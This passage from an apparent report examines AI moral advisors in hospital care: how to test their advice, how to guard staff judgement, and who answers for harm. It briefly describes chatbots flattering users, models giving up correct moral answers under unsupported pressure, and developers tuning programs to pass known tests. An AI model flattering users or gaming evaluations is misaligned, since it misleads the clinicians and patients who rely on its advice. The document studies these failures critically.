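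More hopefully, AI can train moral judgement, as the Socratic assistant is meant to do. In group discussions of moral questions, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) found that people supported or qualified their claims slightly more often if the group included a supportive AI teammate (an average score of 0.86, compared with 0.76 in groups without AI). A contrarian teammate made no difference (0.77). These scores measure reasoning while the AI was present, so they don't show that anyone learned to reason better alone. A supportive teammate might also flatter people.

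*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports three pilot studies of structured exercises for people who oversee AI. Participants became more engaged and seemed to reason better about moral questions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the pilots mainly tested whether the exercises were practical. People also designed the exercises, and the pilots did not test advice from a machine.

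Neither view has much support yet. The evidence that these programs train their users' judgement consists of a few small, short-term results. The argument that they weaken it rests on a plausible theory and evidence from a different kind of task. A hospital should therefore not assume that a program will educate its staff just because it asks them questions.

### Protecting the last word

Hospitals could try to protect their staff's judgement in several ways, and researchers have tested some of them.

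| Safeguard | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff record their own view before seeing the advice | Criminal guilt, pre-trial risk, food choices | Reduces the harm done by wrong advice |
| The program warns that it makes mistakes | An imaginary medical diagnosis | Reduces the harm but does not remove it |
| The program says that the advice comes from AI | Personal conflicts | No detectable protection |
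| The chatbot uses a less human tone | Personal conflicts | No detectable protection |
| Staff give written reasons for following advice as well as for rejecting it | Apparently untested for moral advice | Unknown |
| An ethicist reviews cases where staff and program disagree | Apparently untested for moral advice | Unknown |

Of the ways to help people exercise their own judgement, having them record their view before they see the AI's has the best support. Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Some people judged each defendant before seeing the AI's assessment and others afterwards. The wrong assessment reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging. Agudo and colleagues cite similar results from Green and Chen, who asked people to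 predict which defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and from Buçinca and colleagues, who asked people to replace ingredients in a meal. In the food experiment, judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

All of these tasks had a correct answer, and people may find a moral view harder to give up once they have committed to it. A sycophantic chatbot may also endorse whatever view the nurse shows it, so she should record hers where the chatbot can't use it and describe the case without saying which option she prefers. The "expert critic" of the 1990s instead examined the user's own solution, which was safer with a program that followed fixed rules than it would be with a chatbot that tends to agree.

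Warning people about AI errors is a simpler safeguard. Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to diagnose an imaginary disease with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Students who learned that it was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than those who learned that it was right 80% of the time, although the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. A general warning about AI errors also helped in a second experiment. But in a third, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI.

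Sending disagreements to an ethicist would partly answer Byrnes and Robinson's point about cost. Suppose there are 100 cases like the one in the illustration, in which clinicians are right 55% of the time and the program 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they would disagree in 47 cases, and the ethicist could skip the other 53. The clinician and the program would both be right in 44 of those and make the same mistake in the other nine, which nobody would catch.

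This works only if clinicians reach their own view before they see the program's. If they see its recommendation first and drift towards it, most disagreements will disappear, and the ethicist will lose the chance to correct them. The same would happen if the program's recommendations drifted towards the clinicians' views. Hospital records would then show clinicians and the program agreeing about nearly every patient, and managers might take this as evidence that both were doing well.

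## How the quality of moral advice can be tested

The clinician in the earlier illustration could revise her opinion sensibly because she knew that her advisor was right in 80% of cases. The developers of a diagnostic program can get such a figure by comparing its diagnoses with laboratory results, but moral advice has no such check. Even if the 17-year-old stopped his antiretrovirals and fell ill, this would not show that the staff were wrong to honour his refusal.

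Testers can mark some errors in moral advice much as they would mark a wrong diagnosis. An advisor can misstate the law on consent, overlook a wish that the patient has written down, or recommend something that almost everyone considers wrong. But two advisors could avoid all of these errors and still disagree about the boy.

For cases like his, researchers have used several substitutes for the missing answers.

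| Measure | What a good result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ethicists | The advice matches what experienced people would say | That those people are right |
| Consistency | The answer does not depend on luck or wording | That the answer is good, since a program can repeat a mistake |
| Agreement between models | Switching to another product would not change the advice | That the models have not all learned the same mistake |
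| Resistance to irrelevant pressure | Users cannot change the verdict just by insisting | That a good argument would change it |
| Quality of reasoning | The advice covers the relevant considerations and draws a sensible conclusion | That the reasoning produced the conclusion |

### Agreement with doctors and ethicists

METHAD's designers used the first of these measures and reported that the system matched ethicists' verdicts in 75% of unseen cases. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic in the United States applied the same measure to three chatbots. They wrote 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy, involving matters such as consent, confidentiality and refusal of treatment, each ending in a yes-or-no question. They then compared the chatbots' answers with the majority answer of five physicians from emergency medicine,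 surgery and radiology.

The team then reworded the questions and instructions until they could not reduce the disagreements further. The table gives the results before and after this rewording. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Matches before (of 44) | Kappa before | Matches after (of 44) | Kappa after |
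|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27 | 0.32 | 39 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 0.14 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 0 | 38 | 0.73 |

Before the tuning, the physicians agreed well with one another (0.77) and so did the models (0.73), but the two groups hardly agreed with each other. The researchers would have missed this disagreement if they had tested only whether the models agreed among themselves.

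The improvement is hard to interpret because the team tuned the prompts on the same 44 cases that they used to measure it. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in the girl's best interest. The reworded question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no, because her guardian had to consent. The new wording reveals that consent is the issue, and a nurse who already knew that would have little need for the advice. The original wording was also vague, which may partly explain the low first scores.

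Even a panel of ethicists instead of physicians would not have removed the basic limitation of this measure. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks that benchmarks often confuse. One is predicting the judgements a population would give on a question, and the other is reaching a judgement by a valid argument from the principles of a moral theory and the relevant facts. A model can succeed at either and fail at the other. It might correctly predict that most nurses would honour the boy's refusal without being able to give a valid argument for doing so, or argue validly from a principle that most nurses reject.

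Most benchmarks test the first task. For the second, Kierans and colleagues found no shared record of what each moral theory requires in a range of cases, so each research team writes its own and the results are hard to compare. Kierans and colleagues want experts from several ethical traditions to build a shared record. Researchers could use it to check answers to questions such as "What would a utilitarian do?", but the nurses would still have to decide whether to accept utilitarianism.

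### Agreement between models

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, tested five models without an answer key. They wrote 60 dilemmas about clinical practice, technology, research and public health, and gave each dilemma to each model three times. The models had to answer yes or no, with yes endorsing the proposed action, and rate their confidence from 0 to 1.

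| Model | Yes answers | Cases with the same answer all three times | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 51 of 60 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 59 of 59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 57 of 60 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 54 of 60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 60 of 60 | 0.80 |

Claude refused to answer one case, which left 59 for comparing the models. Only Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, differed significantly from the others, even though the results ranged from 16.7% to 44.4%.

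Across all pairs of models, the two gave the same answer 79.0% of the time. This sounds high, but models that answered at random would often agree too. About 37% of the answers were yes and 63% were no. Two random answers drawn in those proportions would both be yes 0.37 × 0.37 of the time and both be no 0.63 × 0.63 of the time, which adds up to about 53%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

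κ = (0.79 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.47 ≈ 0.55

The models' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They disagreed in 27 of the 59 cases. Llama-3-8B was the only dissenter in 13 of those, so the other four disagreed among themselves in only 14 cases, about a quarter of the total. For a sizeable minority of patients, the advice would still depend on which of those four models a hospital chose.

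Consistency alone does not show that advice is good, since a program that answered no to every question would be perfectly consistent. Llama-3-8B's answers never changed, and five out of six were no. Inconsistency is more informative because it is always a fault in yes-or-no advice. DeepSeek-R1's answers changed in nine cases, so a nurse who asked about one of those cases would have received advice that depended partly on luck.

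Models can give the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' justifications in seven cases where all five had answered no, and found that the main justifications differed materially in two.

The dilemmas had a median length of only 18 words. The boy's case at that length might read: "A 17-year-old who has had HIV since birth is tired of hospital routine and refuses his antiretroviral drugs." This leaves out how well he understands his illness and how often the staff would have to force the drugs on him, which the on-call ethicist found decisive. The team included no trained ethicist and tested the models only in English. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the yes rates are mainly useful as an example of what a hospital could measure for itself.

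### Pressure that should make no difference

A good advisor changes its recommendation when it learns something relevant, but not when someone merely insists. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models can tell the difference. They used 2,000 moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark and 1,000 factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before the question, they inserted a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most other respondents favoured one of the options. The note sometimes favoured the benchmark's answer and sometimes the other one.

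The table shows how often the most strongly worded notes changed the answers of nine models, on average.

| Questions | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | Right answers abandoned after a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

The models followed helpful notes more often than misleading ones on factual questions, but followed both equally often on moral questions. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised both rates on moral questions to about 51%, and telling them not to conform to outside opinion lowered both to about 17%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models don't distinguish helpful moral pressure from misleading pressure, so making them harder to sway would also stop them from accepting corrections.

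The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Before reading any note, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what random guessing would score. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, whether a note agrees with the key should not affect the model's response, and the two rates should be about equal. GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, which is odd for such a capable model and suggests a problem with the questions or with their conversion to a two-option format.

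The experiment shows that unsupported assertions can change models' answers. On average, the models changed more than a third of their moral answers, and the rate for misleading notes ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-70B to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since real agreement among experts is evidence. But the models could not check whether the experts really agreed, and a senior doctor could easily type that everyone on the ward agrees.

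Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put a short, irrelevant passage before each moral scenario, about something like a bad smell or a pleasant picnic. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages made Llama-3.2-3B an average of 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action.

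Adding any unrelated text seems to have caused much of that drop, because the largest drop relative to a neutral passage was only nine points. Three of the four models in the main experiments were also very small by current standards. This kind of test is still relevant to hospitals, where patient records are full of details irrelevant to the moral question. People may have the same weakness. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which lawnmower noise made people less helpful, although critics dispute such findings.

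Resistance to pressure is valuable only if the advisor also responds to reasons, so a tester should try both pressure and reasons. For example, the tester could first tell the program that the consultant disagrees with its recommendation, and then that a once-daily version of the boy's treatment has become available. The program should change its advice only in response to the news about the treatment.

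### Marking the reasoning

Testers can grade the reasoning in moral advice even when people disagree about the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers listed what a good answer should do, such as identify who would be affected. An automated grader then checks a model's answer against the list. Leading models scored only about 60% to 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that those scores underrate the models, because a person answering an open question would not mention every relevant consideration either. They therefore gave the models the same task as the philosophers, which was to list the relevant considerations in each case. On 100 cases, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored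 68% to 72%.

They also found that 44% of the items on the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that items should be general. Rewriting those items to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Because scores depend this much on how the items are written, the benchmark can't support fine comparisons between models.

But listing considerations seems to be the easy part of moral reasoning. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, listed 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is a different task from organising them into a reasonable answer. A chatbot could give the boy's nurses a complete list, including his autonomy, his health, their own distress and the number of doses, without helping them decide what to do.

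Noticing what information is missing may be more useful. According to *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), most tests use tidy cases with the moral features clearly marked, and few check whether a model recognises that it needs more information. In the imagined conversation with the Socratic assistant, the nurse made most progress when the assistant asked exactly what the boy was refusing. A benchmark that supplied this fact at the start could not credit the assistant for asking.

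Fluent moral language is a poor guide to the quality of moral advice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that models of every size overwhelmingly wrote in the style that psychologists associate with the highest stages of moral development, so a test that rewarded this style would pass nearly all of them. The paper suggests testing models with pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer is wrong.

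A group led by Haas calls this kind of imitation the "facsimile problem" in a *Nature* paper on evaluating models. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises the group's distinction between moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which means giving them for the right reasons. UAB, a co-author's university, quotes the *Nature* paper's claim that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

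The difference matters more to a hospital that wants to predict the program's advice about its next patients than to a nurse, who can judge an argument on its merits. A practical way to test this is to change one fact in a case and run it again, as an investigator might to find a hidden bias. But according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Haas and colleagues raise the difficulty that considerations also interact. Some tests therefore need to change several facts together.

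### Personality tests and functional criteria

Giving a model a questionnaire about its values and predicting its advice from the score would be much easier than testing the advice directly. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether such predictions are accurate. They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being" and produces separate scores for care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

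They then asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. For each of the five values, such as loyalty, the correlation between a model's questionnaire score and how often it recommended the course favoring that value was either weak or negative.

The questionnaire scores were also unstable. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options without changing their meaning, the models kept only 40% to 72% of their answers. The models also gave rather similar advice, which left little variation for any test to predict. For example, the share of advice that favoured authority ranged only from 23% to 34%. The study doesn't rule out that a better questionnaire could predict the advice, but a hospital has no reason to rely on this one.

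Human questionnaires have a similar weakness, because the values a model reports may not match the choices it makes. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models and 47 people reported with their choices in everyday scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Testers should therefore evaluate the advice a model gives when asked for it.

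Older criteria for moral machines assumed that people could inspect a program's rules. Nobody can do this with a large language model, so *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) proposes ten criteria that mostly concern observable behaviour.

| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Its answers stay within the range that people can defend |
| Context sensitivity | It responds to the morally relevant details |
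| Normative integrity | It keeps to a defined set of values and resists bias |
| Metaethical awareness | It acknowledges reasonable disagreement and the limits of its knowledge |
| Systemic resilience | It withstands manipulation and unexpected input |
| Trustworthiness | Its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it |
| Partial transparency | It gives useful, if incomplete, insight into its decisions |
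| Functional autonomy | It can work without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | It finds sound answers to new problems and can criticise accepted norms |

Brophy wrote these requirements for machines that act, and uses a driverless bus as the main example. Most of them also suit an advisor, but a hospital that wants its staff to make the decisions does not need an advisor with functional autonomy. Metaethical awareness is more important for an advisor than for a bus, which has to act even when ethicists disagree. An advisor can tell the nurses that informed people are divided about mature minors.

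The criteria of concordance and moral imagination can conflict. Brophy gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery despite always having been taught that this is wrong. A model trained on that society's writings might condemn him, and it would score well on concordance if the judges came from the same society. Moral imagination is supposed to correct for this, but judges who share a prejudice would probably mark down any model that challenged it.

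For partial transparency, Brophy accepts "sound confabulation", a good justification that the model composed after reaching its answer. Such a justification might satisfy the boy's nurses but not an investigator. Brophy suggests ways to measure most of the criteria, including expert panels, ambiguous questions and deliberate attacks, but admits that the methods are at an early stage. The criteria have no pass marks and no order of priority, so two hospitals could apply them to the same program and reach opposite decisions.

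### Whose morality the tests measure

All of these tests depend on somebody's moral outlook. The Mayo Clinic panel came from one American hospital, and its case about the girl's elbow depends on who may consent for a child in Virginia. Countries differ in how much say they give to parents and to teenagers, so the majority answer about a 17-year-old might be different in another country. Mitsuyama and colleagues point out that testing in English leaves open whether a model has a Western bias, though it does not prove that it has one. They cite MedEthicEval, a test based on Chinese medical ethics, as another approach. A hospital whose patients speak several languages would need to test a model with the same questions in each language.

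Even within one language, models may represent a narrow range of opinion. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked a model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements of it, then compared how often the model and people judged the behaviour acceptable. The rates were close when people agreed, but when people were evenly divided, the rates for GPT models differed from theirs by about 34 percentage points, because the models tended to repeat one verdict, usually "acceptable".

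The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Prompting the models with values that people had raised in similar dilemmas improved the match between the models' judgements and people's by 64.3%.

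An advisor that answered yes half the time because the public is evenly divided would fail any test of consistency and would be useless to a nurse. It would do better to give the same answer each time and report that people are divided and what each side finds persuasive. Russo and colleagues asked the models for a verdict and a reason, so their results do not show how well the models would describe the disagreement if asked.

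The larger worry is that one popular advisor could reduce moral disagreement by giving everyone the same arguments. If most hospitals in a country used a model that raises autonomy first, staff everywhere would hear the case for the boy's refusal before the case against it. Consulting a rival product might not help much, since *Knowing But Not Doing* found that different models' answers to a values questionnaire correlated at 0.85 or more, while people's answers varied widely. These studies compare models with people at one moment, so they do not show that anyone's views have narrowed. Such narrowing is plausible, though, because Lyu and colleagues found that a chatbot can shift moral judgements for weeks.

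A defender of the models can reply that human consultants also differ. The Mayo physicians' kappa of 0.77 means that they sometimes disagreed about fairly simple cases. What happens to the boy may depend on which ethicist is on call, and it is hard to see why he should have to accept that. A single program would at least treat similar patients alike.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects perfect agreement from machines, but it does not address the worry about uniformity. When consultants differ, one consultant's mistake affects patients at one hospital, and colleagues elsewhere may notice that they would have decided otherwise. A mistake in a shared model affects patients everywhere, and there may be nobody left who would decide differently and notice it. But the developer can correct it everywhere at once. The reply also needs better figures, because the Mayo physicians' 0.77 and the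 0.55 for the models in Mitsuyama's audit come from different cases and cannot show that doctors agree more than models do.

### What a hospital could demand

A hospital could reasonably ask for evidence of the following before its staff used an advisor:

- **Realistic cases.** The test should use full case histories like those its own staff face, including irrelevant details and missing facts. The developer should not have seen them.
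- **No clear errors.** On questions with an agreed answer, such as what the law requires, assessors should count mistakes and report the serious ones individually.
- **A human comparison.** Several ethicists from different backgrounds should answer the same cases independently, with patients or members of the public alongside them. The program should not stray from the ethicists' answers much more often than they differ from one another.
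- **Controlled changes.** Testers should repeat each case, reword it, translate it, add pressure without reasons, and then change a fact that matters.
- **Honest handling of disagreement.** Where the ethicists are divided, the program should say so and present each side's best argument.
- **Blind marking.** Ethicists should grade the reasoning without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it. The blind ratings of GPT-4's answers to newspaper dilemmas show that this is feasible, though they measured usefulness to readers.

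The number of cases also matters. If a program agreed with the panel on 80% of 60 cases, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. With 400 cases, it would be about four. A general set of 60 might also include only one or two teenagers who refuse treatment, so a good overall score would be little evidence that the program could advise well on the boy's case. A hospital without enough cases of each kind could limit the program to the kinds it had tested.

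The results would apply only to the version tested. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or appearance, so the hospital should require notice of any update and rerun the same cases before staff use the new version. The hospital would need to keep those cases secret, because a developer who had seen them could tune the program to pass, much as the Mayo team tuned its prompts.

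## Who answers for the advice, and what rules now apply

Even a program that passes every test will sometimes give bad advice. If staff follow that advice and harm a patient, the patient can reasonably ask who made the decision, why, and what they will do about the harm. Accountability is the duty to answer such questions and bear the consequences.

A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame, and legal liability can differ from both. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that people can be morally responsible for harm without being legally liable for it, and vice versa. For example, a hospital might have to compensate a patient even though none of its staff did anything wrong, and a nurse might deserve blame for a cruelty that no court would punish.

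### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing and what would probably follow. A person who lost control through recklessness, or was ignorant through negligence, is not excused.

Both conditions go back to Aristotle, whose examples Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Blame It on the AI?*. Someone who unknowingly gives a thirsty person a poisoned drink has an excuse, provided they could not reasonably have known about the poison and regret what they did when they find out. Someone who did not notice what they were doing because they were drunk has no excuse. A person who does something shameful because a tyrant threatens their family may be excused, but only if no one could have resisted the pressure and refusing would have done more harm.

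Constantinescu and colleagues divide each condition in two. On their account, a morally responsible agent must:

- cause an outcome through something it starts and controls (causation)
- act without coercion, on its own will and intention (freedom)
- know the relevant details of the situation (knowledge)
- be able to judge the moral significance of what it does (deliberation).

They apply these conditions to an advisor like the one Giubilini and Savulescu proposed. In their version of Sparrow's story, Adam's comatose father, Zack, was a committed utilitarian who always put other people's interests first. Adam consults an app that has learned his own values. They argue that if he follows its advice to let Zack die, the app is not responsible, because it meets none of the four conditions.

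On causation, Adam raised the question, opened the app and gave the doctors his answer, so the app was only his tool. On freedom, its developers chose its data and purpose, and it can't depart from the preferences Adam gave it. Constantinescu and colleagues compare it to someone who votes under threat of death, rather than to someone who votes for a candidate after reading a favourable article. On knowledge, the app has only the facts about Zack that somebody supplied or that its designers made it ask for, whereas a human advisor can draw on their past to think of the right questions. On deliberation, it lacks the moral experience that practical wisdom comes from.

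The argument about causation would also excuse human advisors. If Adam had consulted a priest, the decision would still have been Adam's, yet people hold human advisors responsible for what they recommend. A doctor who carelessly recommends the wrong drug shares the blame even though the patient swallows it. Constantinescu and colleagues answer that human advisors can act on their own purposes, but that is a point about freedom, not causation. Their argument about knowledge is also dated. An ethicist on the telephone knows only what the nurses tell her, and a current chatbot can ask follow-up questions that no designer wrote.

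Their survey of earlier work includes a better reason, from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. He holds that responsibility is partly a relationship between someone who acts and someone affected, who is entitled to demand an explanation. A chatbot can produce an explanation, but it faces no penalty if the explanation is bad, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay in compensation. Christian List, however, argues that AI systems needing little human input would be new agents in their own right. Constantinescu and colleagues cite his argument but remain sceptical of it.

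They conclude that people always bear the responsibility when they rely on a machine's moral advice, and that a good advisor can increase it. Suppose the Socratic assistant has helped a nurse realise that the 17-year-old is rejecting the hospital routine more than his antiretrovirals. If she still forces the drugs on him, she is more to blame than a nurse who never realised this, because she knew more and was better placed to think it through. If she finds a kinder solution, she deserves more credit. Her greater responsibility does not reduce anyone else's, since responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided.

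### When nobody seems to be responsible

Showing that the machine is not responsible does not show that a person is. Constantinescu and colleagues leave aside how to divide responsibility among the people involved, and it may turn out that none of them meets the conditions for responsibility either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this possibility a responsibility gap in 2004. If a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to blame them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

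Habli and colleagues found something close to this in the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis. It analyses 48 features of a patient's record and recommends doses of fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure for four hours at a time. When Habli and colleagues wrote about it, its developers were still testing it on past records.

The doctor decides whether to follow each recommendation, but has no control over how the system interprets the data. For example, the record can't include the fluid that patients lose through their skin and breath, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. The developers can't specify everything a doctor would want the system to consider, and treatment keeps changing. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions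 for being accountable for the system's decisions. They want to include developers and safety engineers when judging who is accountable, and to revise the conditions.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described an older problem that does not depend on AI, which he called the problem of many hands. So many government officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Several people may be partly at fault, and a full account of who did what would help to identify them. In a true responsibility gap, even such an account would identify nobody who had enough control and knowledge to be held responsible.

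One way to fill a gap would be to make the machine a legal person, as a company is. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported that month. Personhood would also do little for a patient, because the machine could pay compensation only if somebody first gave it money or insurance, and the law could just as easily make them pay the patient directly.

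### A harmful recommendation

The antiretroviral case can show whether bad moral advice leaves no one responsible or only spreads responsibility among many people. Suppose a company has turned METHAD into a product and the boy's hospital has bought it. One night the nurses enter his case, and the program recommends giving him the drugs. The doctor on duty tells them to go ahead. They hold him down twice a day for nine days, until the hospital's ethicist comes back from leave and objects. By then he has a broken wrist, and after he goes home he stops attending the HIV clinic.

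An investigation finds three faults, the first of which concerns the patient's age. METHAD considers whether a patient has reached the age of majority. Meier and colleagues noted that in some places the right to consent to certain treatments does not depend on this, and that anyone using the program there would have to remove the variable. The hospital is in such a place, but nobody removed the variable.

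The second fault is that the nurse rated the boy "moderately capable" instead of "fully capable" on the program's four-level scale of decisional capacity, because he was exhausted. Finally, the program had no input for how many times the staff would have to use force.

| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse who entered the case | Chose the entry for capacity, but not its effect on the result | Knew the boy well, but not that this entry could change the recommendation |
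| Doctor who gave the order | Could have waited or refused | Knew that he understood his illness and that staff would have to use force, but not that the program was counting his age against him |
| Hospital | Chose the program, its settings and the staffing | Could have learned about the age variable before using it |
| Company | Chose the inputs, and could have made every hospital set the age rule at installation | Knew that the law varies |
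| Ethicists who supplied the training verdicts | Chose the verdicts, but not where the company sold the program | Knew the training cases, but not this one |
| Program | None, on Constantinescu and colleagues' account | Held data about the boy, but could not judge its significance |

The company and the hospital are most to blame. Each could easily have prevented the first fault, and neither has an excuse for not knowing about it. The nurse's entry was defensible, and she could not have foreseen its consequences.

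The ethicists' responsibility is the hardest to judge. In one of METHAD's example cases, the parents of a 10-year-old with leukaemia want to stop his chemotherapy because of the side effects, although his prognosis is very good. The ethicists thought treatment should continue, and the program recommended the same. That verdict is reasonable, but a program trained on many similar cases might recommend treatment too readily for a 17-year-old. An ethicist who gave the right answer about the younger child has done nothing wrong, much as the author of a sound textbook is not to blame when a reader misapplies it.

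But besides supplying verdicts, the ethicists on METHAD's team advised on which concepts the program should include and how to connect them. Ethicists who gave such advice for the commercial version would share responsibility for leaving out the use of force. *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* (2022), an article featuring METHAD's lead author, raised the corresponding legal question of whether liability would fall on those who trained the system or on the hospital's staff.

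So several people share responsibility in this case, and there is no responsibility gap. A gap could still arise if the hospital had set up the program correctly, the entries were accurate, the doctor had good reason to trust the recommendation, and the program failed because of a combination of weights that no reasonable test would have revealed. This is more likely with a chatbot, since nobody can read its rules. Even then, whoever chose to rely on a system that could fail unpredictably is responsible for taking that risk, if not for the particular mistake.

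### Is it fair to blame the clinician?

The usual answer is simpler: the professional who uses the system is responsible for the result. An expert interviewed for *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education* wanted medical schools to teach that "any mistake or harm remains the physician's responsibility", because that is what a medical licence means. The management critics of the early 1990s took the same view of managers who used expert systems. The rule has advantages, since the patient knows whom to ask and the doctor has a strong motive to check the advice.

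Holding the doctor responsible is less attractive if the doctor could neither inspect the advice nor safely ignore it. Habli and colleagues argue that calling a system "advisory" does not ensure accountability, because it leaves doctors in much the same dilemma about authority that Byrnes and Robinson described. Doctors who follow the advice blindly have less control over the decision and understand it less.

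Suppose the hospital gave the boy's doctor ten minutes for the case, required a written defence of every rejected recommendation, and disciplined staff who rejected too many. She would still have had more freedom than the person coerced by a tyrant in Aristotle's example, and protecting the boy would have been worth the risk of discipline. But the hospital would have taken away some of her control, so it should bear a corresponding share of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

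The boy's doctor could not inspect METHAD, but this excuses her less than it would excuse a doctor in the sepsis case, who may have no way of seeing that the AI Clinician's dose is wrong. She could see without reading METHAD's weights that the boy understood his illness and that four people would be holding him down every morning and evening. These facts made the recommendation doubtful. The hidden age variable partly excuses her, because she would have trusted the program less if she had known about it.

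It is therefore fair to blame her for disregarding what she could see, but unfair to expect her to audit software. Because she gave the order, she also owes the boy and his family an explanation of the whole decision, including the parts that were not her fault. A hospital can assign the duty to explain to one person in advance, as long as it doesn't then treat that person as the only one at fault.

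People can be compensated before everyone agrees about blame. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised product liability directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. In an EU hospital, a claim under these rules might cover the boy's wrist, or a medically recognised psychological injury. It would not cover the wrong of overruling him if he suffered no such injury, though that is the mistake a moral advisor is most likely to make.

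### What the records would have to show

The investigation could find the three faults only if somebody had kept the evidence. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that records of AI-assisted decisions should cover what the AI contributed, how the clinician interpreted it, what the patient preferred, what remained uncertain, and what follow-up the two agreed on. The framework is based on 21 sources, which one author coded, and nobody has tested it in practice.

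They would require this when the AI's influence is material, meaning that someone used its output as a reason to choose, exclude or prioritise an option, or to decide how urgent the care was. This test is workable because it covers the recommendation about the boy but not a program that corrected the spelling in his notes.

Their list concentrates on what happened at the bedside. Holding everyone in the boy's case to account would take more.

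| Party | Records | What they would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Each entry and the reason for it, with the boy's own account of his refusal | Whether "moderately capable" was a fair description |
| Doctor | Her view before she saw the recommendation, and her reasons for following it | Whether she made a judgement of her own |
| Hospital | Settings, training, staffing that night, and what happened to staff who had rejected earlier advice | Whether staff were really free to refuse |
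| Company | The version in use, test results by age group, warnings to customers, and earlier complaints | Whether it knew about the problem |
| Ethicists | The reasons for each verdict, and the country whose law they had in mind | Whether they meant the verdict to apply to patients like him |
| Program | The exact recommendation or, for a chatbot, the full conversation and the instructions it was running under | What the staff actually read |

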